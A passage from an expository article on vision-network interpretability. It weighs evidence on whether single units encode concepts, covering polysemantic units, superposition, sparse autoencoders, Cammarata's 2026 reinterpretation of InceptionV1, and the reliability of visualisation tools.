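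One-to-one pairing is also awkward when layers differ in size. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a measure that lets each unit divide its share of the match among several partners. If one layer has two units and the other has three, each unit in the first gives out one half in total, and each unit in the second receives one third. The researchers gradually rotated one network's responses and recalculated the match. If networks shared only the layer's overall geometry, the original axes should match no better than rotated ones. They found that the axes of trained vision networks are not arbitrary, and also used the measure to match networks with brain regions.

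Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher studied both networks and brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), which Zhou and Klindt cite as evidence that single neurons encode the same specific concepts in different brains. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that in nearly every comparison of a language model with another model or with human brain scans, the model's own axes matched better than randomly rotated axes but worse than the best possible ones.

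Closely matching units in two networks are not necessarily concept units, because two networks with the same design and training pictures could both develop a unit that mixes the same two things. Networks whose units match poorly may still share features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that different networks can arrange the same features differently across their units.

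Zhou and Klindt therefore asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret also have the closest counterparts in other networks. One would expect this if networks recover the same causes, which their theorems allow under certain conditions. They scored each unit's interpretability automatically from its most activating images, and took its highest absolute correlation with any unit in another network. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the relationship was positive in all twelve ordered pairs of networks. It was also positive, but weaker, in language models.

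The consistency across such different designs is impressive, although it shows only a tendency, not that every interpretable unit has a close match in another network. The evidence from monkeys is much weaker. Zhou and Klindt used recordings of 110 neurons from one macaque and 58 from another while the animals viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between a neuron's interpretability and its best match in the other monkey was 0.158 for the 110 neurons (p = 0.099) and 0.135 for the 58 (p = 0.31). Neither is significant at the 5% level, which would require correlations of about 0.19 for the larger sample and 0.26 for the smaller. Even if the correlations are real, interpretability accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how well neurons match.

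Combinations of measurements may match better across individuals than single measurements do. In brain scans of people looking at photographs, Klindt and colleagues found that clusters of activity carried over from one person to another better than single voxels did. A voxel is a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons, so this result provides little evidence about single neurons.

### What people recognise

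An overlap score depends on a fixed list of concepts, and a correlation does not show whether people can make sense of a unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood 767 units from nine networks, two of them vision transformers, using about 76,000 usable responses from online workers. A worker saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

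People were right about 80% of the time for every network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units did not become clearer as networks grew, from GoogLeNet's 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B's 89 million, even though a larger network has more units, which might therefore have to share features less. Pre-training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million did not help either. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

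The 80% figure applies only to extreme cases, because the two new pictures were among those that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers repeated the task on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, accuracy dropped sharply. Units that were easy to interpret in the first task were not necessarily easy in the harder one. The researchers also found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it.

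This study tested only units, so it can't show whether they are better than other directions. To make that comparison, Klindt and colleagues replaced the human judges with the similarity measure from their rectifier test. The measure agreed moderately well with the human responses for the early layers of ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, and less well for later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer with 256 units.

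The researchers found directions in this layer with several methods, including clustering and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's directions scored higher than the units, and the clusters scored higher still. The clusters kept their advantage when the researchers formed them from only the clearer half of the units. On less extreme pictures, the clusters were also more predictable than the units, whether predictability was measured by colour, visual similarity or class.

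Klindt and colleagues found that clusters beat units even in an untrained network, so part of this advantage does not depend on what the network has learned. A cluster groups pictures that produce similar activity across the whole layer, so its best examples share much more than one unit's response. But training shifted what the responses captured from colour towards the pictures' class labels.

The same work includes a simpler comparison without clustering. Klindt and colleagues put the units on a common scale, added the responses of every possible pair, and compared each sum's score with that of the better unit in the pair. Most sums scored lower than the better unit, as expected if units are good directions. A substantial share scored higher, though pairing helped the clearest units least.

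In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used human judges to compare single units with learned combinations of units. They recruited 481 people for three experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and analysed the responses of the 392 who met their standards. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most. They then broke down the whole layer's responses to these pictures into ten combinations of units using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the responses as sums of patterns with no negative weights or strengths. They picked the combination that was most often the most active of the ten on those pictures, so they did not select it for clarity or importance.

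The task was like the one Zimmermann and colleagues used, with nine strong and nine weak examples. The researchers noticed that people could sometimes solve it without understanding the unit. If all the weak examples show monkeys, a participant can reject the test picture with a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. They therefore chose weak examples from the same or related classes as the strong ones in the second and third experiments, though they consider this only a partial solution.

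| Network | Matched classes | Correct, units | Correct, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The advantage of combinations grew with depth. People understood combinations better in later layers (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 with depth), while the trend for units was weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests. This fits poorly with the concept-unit view, because one would most expect to find concept units in the later layers.

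The comparison may still favour combinations somewhat. For each combination, the researchers ranked 2,900 pictures, made up of the 2,500 that activated the original unit most and the 400 that activated it least. A strong example of a combination therefore usually had to activate the original unit as well, while a strong example of a unit had to activate only that unit. The experiments also did not test random directions, so they do not show how far units are above that baseline.

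A combination that people understand does little to explain a network if it has no effect on the network's output. Colin and colleagues estimated each direction's contribution to the class score by multiplying its activity by how steeply the score rises with that activity. They found no significant difference between units and combinations in ResNet-50 (p = 0.36), and a slightly larger contribution from combinations in VGG-16 (p = 0.001). So although people prefer combinations to units, the combinations are no less relevant to the decision. However, this method relies on the effect of very small changes in activity, and removing a direction completely can have a different effect.

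The combinations were far from single units. Colin and colleagues measured how close each one came to a single unit, on a scale from 0 (equal weights on every unit) to 1 (all the weight on one unit). The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, equal weights on 100 of them would give 0.40. A weight of 0.5 on one unit, with the rest spread equally over 120 others, would give the same score, so a combination that scores 0.40 can still have a leading unit.

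### Better than random, worse than well chosen

Units can match concepts better than random directions do, even if no concept has a unit of its own. Suppose a layer has 256 units, and one concept corresponds to a direction with equal weights on eight of them. If the squares of the weights add up to one, each weight is 1/√8, or about 0.35. This is also the overlap between the concept's direction and each of the eight units, on a scale where 1 means two directions are identical.

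| Direction | Overlap with the concept |
|---|---|
| The right combination of eight units | 1 |
| Any one of the eight units | 0.35 |
| Best of 256 random directions | about 0.19 |
| Typical random direction | about 0.04 |

In this example, a rotation test would favour the units, and people would favour the combination. The best random direction matches the units only when the concept is spread equally over about 28 of them. Fong and Vedaldi's best combinations for outlining materials, parts and objects used only about 8 to 16 units. If the weights in those combinations were roughly equal, the concepts would still be easier to find in single units than in random directions. The 80% fall in the rotation test is therefore not evidence that each detected concept has a dedicated unit.

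The same calculation applies to removing directions. If the layer's activity lies along the concept's direction, switching off one of the eight units weakens the concept's signal by 12.5%. Removing the best of the random directions weakens it by only about 3.5%. This fits the finding that removing random mixtures of AlexNet's units caused smaller losses on particular classes than removing single units did.

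With these results, supporters of the concept-unit view can answer the objection that researchers would have found equally good detectors in any direction. Training favours the units' own axes, and some units recur almost exactly in separately trained networks. But supporters can no longer assume that a single unit is the best direction for describing a concept. They would have to show, for each concept, that adding other units improves the description little. That may be true of the clearest units, which gained least from being paired, but it is not true of the average unit that people judged.

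The results support the distributed view that units should be read together, but they rule out its most extreme version, in which the axes are arbitrary and only the layer's overall geometry matters. A distributed code in a rectified network can still concentrate a concept in relatively few units. An experimenter who starts from one unit and looks for others that improve it may therefore find the concept much sooner than one who searches the layer at random.

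## Why some units respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Its response alone does not show which of them is in the picture. The best-known example is unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether the unit might detect something cats and cars share. They rejected the idea because feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common pattern.

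If training arbitrarily made a unit respond to both cats and cars, researchers could study it indefinitely without finding a sensible name for it. They would have to decode a layer full of such units as a whole. But if the unit detects a property that cats and cars share, it could be a concept unit for something nobody had thought to look for.

### Cars in the dog units

Olah and colleagues also found a circuit that seemed to show such a mixture forming. A unit in layer 4c detects cars, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheels in the lower part. It feeds several units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and that layer has no dedicated car unit.

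The researchers called this mixing "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a clean car detector and then mixed it with other things. They explained it by superposition, in which features share units. Sharing would leave more units free for important tasks, and a later layer could still detect dogs as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

Suppose three units each respond with 1 to a different kind of dog, and all three respond with 1 to a car. A later unit can detect cars by adding the three responses and subtracting 2. Another can detect the first kind of dog by subtracting the other two responses from the first. The table shows both totals after the rectifier.

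| Picture shows | Responses of the three units | Car detector | Detector for the first dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second kind of dog | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and first kind of dog | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The layer can represent four things with three units, but only reliably when one appears at a time. The network misses a dog beside a car, and it misses both dogs when two kinds of dog appear together. The scheme also depends on a later unit responding to the combination that stands for a car. If none does, the layer does not usefully represent the car.

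*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer can have mixed units without superposition, so the cat-and-car unit alone is weak evidence of superposition. The car circuit seemed to be stronger evidence because a clean unit came before the mixture.

### What sparse autoencoders find in InceptionV1

If a layer does spread its features over many units, a sparse autoencoder might recover them. It approximates the layer's activity x at one position in a picture as

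x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, and fᵢ is the strength of that direction at that position. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. Olshausen and Field's program had a similar aim but searched for the best strengths for every patch. A sparse autoencoder learns weights that compute them in one step.

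Gorton trained an autoencoder for each of the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as units. For the last two of these layers, the autoencoder covered only one branch, which is one of the layer's parallel groups of units with different filter sizes. The training data were five billion samples of activity on ImageNet photographs. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activity more often.

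Gorton judged the results using feature visualisations and photographs from ten bands of activity, from near zero to the maximum. Sampling the full range is a better check than looking at the strongest examples alone. One unit that earlier researchers could not classify contributed to directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine striped patterns. Another responded to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split this response into a direction for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries.

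Gorton found the additional curve detectors by repeating the OpenAI team's test with drawn curves. The information about the missing orientations must come at least partly from units that nobody had counted as curve detectors.

The clearest mixed unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. As the penalty rose, the direction for both orientations weakened and the two single-orientation directions grew stronger.

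This fits the idea that the unit mixes two features, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the penalty. A penalty can favour directions that the network never uses as features. Suppose a layer has one unit for red and one for round, and both respond with 1 to a red ball. Separate directions for red and round need strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single "red ball" direction of the same length reproduces this activity with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41. If red balls are common, an autoencoder with spare directions will tend to learn the combined direction, although the network computes red and round separately. To find out whether InceptionV1 treats the two curves as different features, one would have to check whether later units use them differently.

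Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early stage of the work and does not try to show systematically that they are typical. The examples also come from the early layers, well before the units for cats, cars and dogs.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to layers 4a to 4e, which include both of the disputed examples. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many dead directions, which are rarely or never active. Bozoukov used a version that keeps the 32 strongest directions at each position and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Each dictionary covered a whole layer, because a feature can extend across several branches, and had 16 times as many directions as the layer had units.

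The features were unevenly distributed across the branches. In layer 4a, the branch with 5 by 5 filters specialised in complex shapes. In the next four layers, most of that branch's features concerned animals, such as animals facing left, parts of animals or particular kinds of dog. Colour features in layer 4d were mostly in the branch with 1 by 1 filters, which makes sense because these filters cannot compare neighbouring positions. Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which directions for left-facing and right-facing animals fed a direction for animal faces, which fed directions for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

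In layer 4d, directions for animal parts had 40% to 60% of their norm in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 528 units. Related features would be unlikely to gather in one branch if the network packed features wherever there was room, so the mixing is probably not completely arbitrary. But if the norm means a direction's length, the figures are less striking than they look. A random direction would already have about 35% of its norm in that branch, because lengths combine as the square root of a sum of squares. With squared lengths, the random figure would be only 12%. Bozoukov also judged the features from photographs and visualisations, without independent raters or a comparison with the units themselves.

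### Splitting a unit by its inputs

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single mixed unit instead of a whole layer and divides it into several "virtual" units, each with its own circuit of inputs. The method collects the photographs that activate the unit most and calculates, for each one, how much every unit in an earlier layer contributed to the response. It then groups photographs with similar contributions.

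For example, suppose a unit receives input from four units, and a cat and a car both give it a total of 10.

| Picture | Whiskers | Fur | Wheels | Windscreen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The unit responds equally to both pictures, but the contributions are very different, so the method puts the pictures in different groups. One virtual unit then stands for cats and the other for cars.

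Dreyer and colleagues tested this on ResNets trained on ImageNet. They judged the groups with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. If the method works, CLIP should represent photographs more similarly within a group than across groups. On this test, grouping by contributions worked better than grouping by the activity of units in the layer.

This is good evidence that the method can sort a mixed unit's pictures into more consistent sets, but not that the sets are unrelated. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths for three layers. The two paths inhibit each other, and a single unit then combines them to detect dog heads facing either way. Grouping by contributions would probably split this unit in two, even though both halves represent a dog's head.

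Virtual units also don't change what the next layer receives. The cat and the car in the table both produce a 10, so later units need other inputs to tell the two apart.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI and has since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the team misread its own examples. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay from October 2026, argues that the car circuit is a case of ordinary generalisation. The supposed dog units do receive a signal from the car unit, but no later unit reads the combination that was supposed to represent a car. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

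*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes how Cammarata's team traced the car signal through the network and switched off parts of the circuit. They concluded that the "dog" units detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. Later layers combine this information with other evidence in separate circuits for cars and dogs.

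On this account, the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape. Newsroom America reports the same in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), its summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. According to Leiphone, the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame and the V-shaped water jets of a fireboat also activate the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its total.

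If this is right, the unit could be a concept unit for a shape rather than an object. Its response would not show whether the picture contains a cat or a car. The network would need other units to decide that, so its code for cats would be distributed even if every unit in the layer had a clear meaning.

Cammarata's general explanation for mixed units is "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts by responding to one thing and, during training, comes to respond to related things, then to things related to those. One unit in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone gives a visual example of a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the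 broccoli would think the combination was random.

The idea is plausible, but it could explain almost any pair of responses, because a chain of similarities can connect almost any two things. Such a chain is easy to invent once we know what a unit responds to after training. A convincing test would predict, from an early stage of training, what else the unit will come to respond to, and then check whether it does.

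### Retrained versions of InceptionV1

Cammarata also retrained the network, which provides more general evidence than two reinterpreted examples. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no easily interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata blames a design that made the later layers "overflow" and weak visualisation tools that made them look even worse. In the retrained network, which has the same size and training data but newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret.

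If a network of the same size, trained on the same pictures, has hardly any unclear units, then having too few units cannot fully explain the unclear units in InceptionV1. This is the essay's best argument against superposition in that network. However, the two networks may not have to fit the same information into the last layer's units. Many newer designs have skip connections, which carry activity around a layer and add it back afterwards, so some information can bypass the units.

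The figure of 99% to 100% also depends on what counts as easy to interpret. Leiphone lists ConvNeXt, a modern design, among those with over 99% clear units in the last layer, but Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people understood its units no better than those of InceptionV1. Both results can be true, because Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict responses from example photographs and did not look only at the last layer. Other people may not be able to predict the responses of a unit that seems clear to an expert.

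Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one unit responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate units for particular kinds. Leiphone reports that, in a more extreme test, Cammarata reduced layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 units to ten and trained the network from scratch. All ten units were clearly interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for different orientations, and two responded to various round shapes.

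This is a 48-fold reduction, and it produced broader units instead of arbitrary mixtures. But superposition is less likely in an early layer, because sharing units works best for rare features and curves are common. A layer with ten units might drop the less important shapes, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did with features that were always present. Shrinking a late layer, where the features include whales and padlocks, would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

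### Predictions that differ

Both explanations allow a unit to respond to both cats and cars, but they predict different results for other measurements. In the table, "crowding" means that a network with too few units uses the same unit for unrelated things because they rarely interfere with each other.

| Question | Crowding predicts | Broad generalisation predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
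| What else activates a mixed unit? | Only the separate things it stores | Other things with the shared property | Foxes, flames and water jets activate the cat-and-car unit, as Leiphone reports |
| Do later units read a combination that separates the things? | Yes | Not necessarily | Cammarata found no such readout in the car circuit |
| What happens with fewer units? | More unrelated things per unit | Broader categories | Broader categories in Cammarata's retrained networks |
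| Which things share a unit? | Things that rarely appear together | Things that look alike or appear together | Apparently no direct test |
| Does retraining from new starting weights give the same mixtures? | Often not | Usually | Apparently no direct test |

*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the first prediction with a unit that responds to both cats and cars. If the unit detects sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers tried this kind of test on such units and found that only cats and cars activated them. The foxes and fireboats are evidence against this, at least for unit 55 of layer 4e.

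A few striking pictures cannot settle this, because people who are looking for a V will find one in many photographs. The tests the OpenAI team used for curves would be more convincing. Researchers could draw V shapes on a plain background, vary the angle between the arms, and see whether the response changes smoothly. They could also choose photographs from across the unit's full range of activity and have people rate them for V shapes without knowing how the unit responded. If the unit detects Vs, a cat with a pointed face should activate it more than a cat with a round one, and a V with no cat or car should activate it strongly.

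The fourth prediction could separate the explanations well. In the rapeseed flower example, the unit also responds to dogs because dogs sometimes appear in fields of flowers. If crowding were the cause, flowers and dogs would be unlikely to share a unit, since sharing causes errors when both are present. One could therefore list what each of many mixed units responds to and count how often those things appear in the same photograph. If they appear together less often than chance, that would favour crowding; if more often, generalisation.

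The fifth prediction is that, if crowding can combine features in many almost equally good ways, one network might combine cats with cars and another might combine cats with boats. Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that many units have close counterparts in separately trained networks, but testing this prediction would require repeating their comparison on mixed units. Even a recurring mixture would not prove generalisation, because two networks trained on the same photographs could crowd the same pair of things together simply because that pair is easy to combine.

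Crowding and generalisation can also happen in the same network. The unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations could be an example of either. Gorton read it as a probable case of superposition, while Cammarata could call it a broader curve detector. Examining how later layers use the unit would help decide between these readings.

### Critics and language models

Cammarata's essay drew strong reactions, though mainly for what it implies about large language models. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought the underlying problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work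 interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

None of these reported objections contradicts the new reading of the cat-and-car unit. Hilton's point can hold even if that reading is correct, because knowing what each unit responds to does not explain how thousands of units together produce an answer. Potts's objection applies more directly, since the essay calls itself a working hypothesis and no one has yet put its general explanation to a test that could easily have refuted it.

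Most of the work that followed in November 2026 also concerns language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, found that units in these models are sparse and predictable, and can be described briefly. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 models need per token (roughly a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One unit responds to inputs that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel,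 but adds the name "John" for both. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same approach could show what the cat-and-car unit does for later layers, but it would have to be tested on that unit rather than inferred from language models.

### Can the instruments be trusted?

Feature visualisation can show that an image activates a unit, but not that the same features activate it in photographs. Leiphone reports that, according to Cammarata, whiskers and fur appeared in earlier visualisations because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that a program designed to maximise a response to V shapes can produce animal features instead. Cammarata's team therefore adjusted the program to keep the activity closer to what real photographs produce.

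In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They built networks with an added circuit that distinguishes visualisations from photographs. A unit in these networks responded to photographs as before, but its visualisation showed an arbitrary picture that the researchers had chosen. Ordinary networks are not designed to produce misleading visualisations, but the researchers also found that an unmodified InceptionV1 processes visualisations very differently from photographs through much of the network.

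These results weaken the original case for the cat-and-car mixture, but they do not establish the V-shape interpretation. The evidence for it still comes from a visualisation, and forcing a visualisation to resemble photographs may add whatever usually appears beside the feature in photographs. The V-shape interpretation also needs support from tests with drawn shapes and ordinary pictures, as the curve detectors had.

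A different problem is that sparse autoencoders can produce sensible-looking features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. On an automated test, the resulting directions were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Méloux and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that other methods, including probes and some experiments that intervene on a network, can also give plausible explanations of untrained networks. In image classifiers, Klindt and colleagues found that clusters of activity were clearer than single units even before training.

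Photographs have structure that does not come from the network. Two patches of striped fur contain similar pixels, so even random filters respond to them in similar ways. A method that groups similar activity will put the two patches together, and a person will accurately describe the group as "striped fur", even though a network with random filters has not learned anything about fur.

An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If an autoencoder finds equally clear directions in both copies, their clarity is not evidence of what training produced. The evidence is stronger if the trained network's directions are clearer, or if removing them damages particular classes. Gorton's drawn curves are a partial safeguard, since they show precisely how each direction responds to a shape. But neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports what the same method finds in an InceptionV1 with random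 weights.
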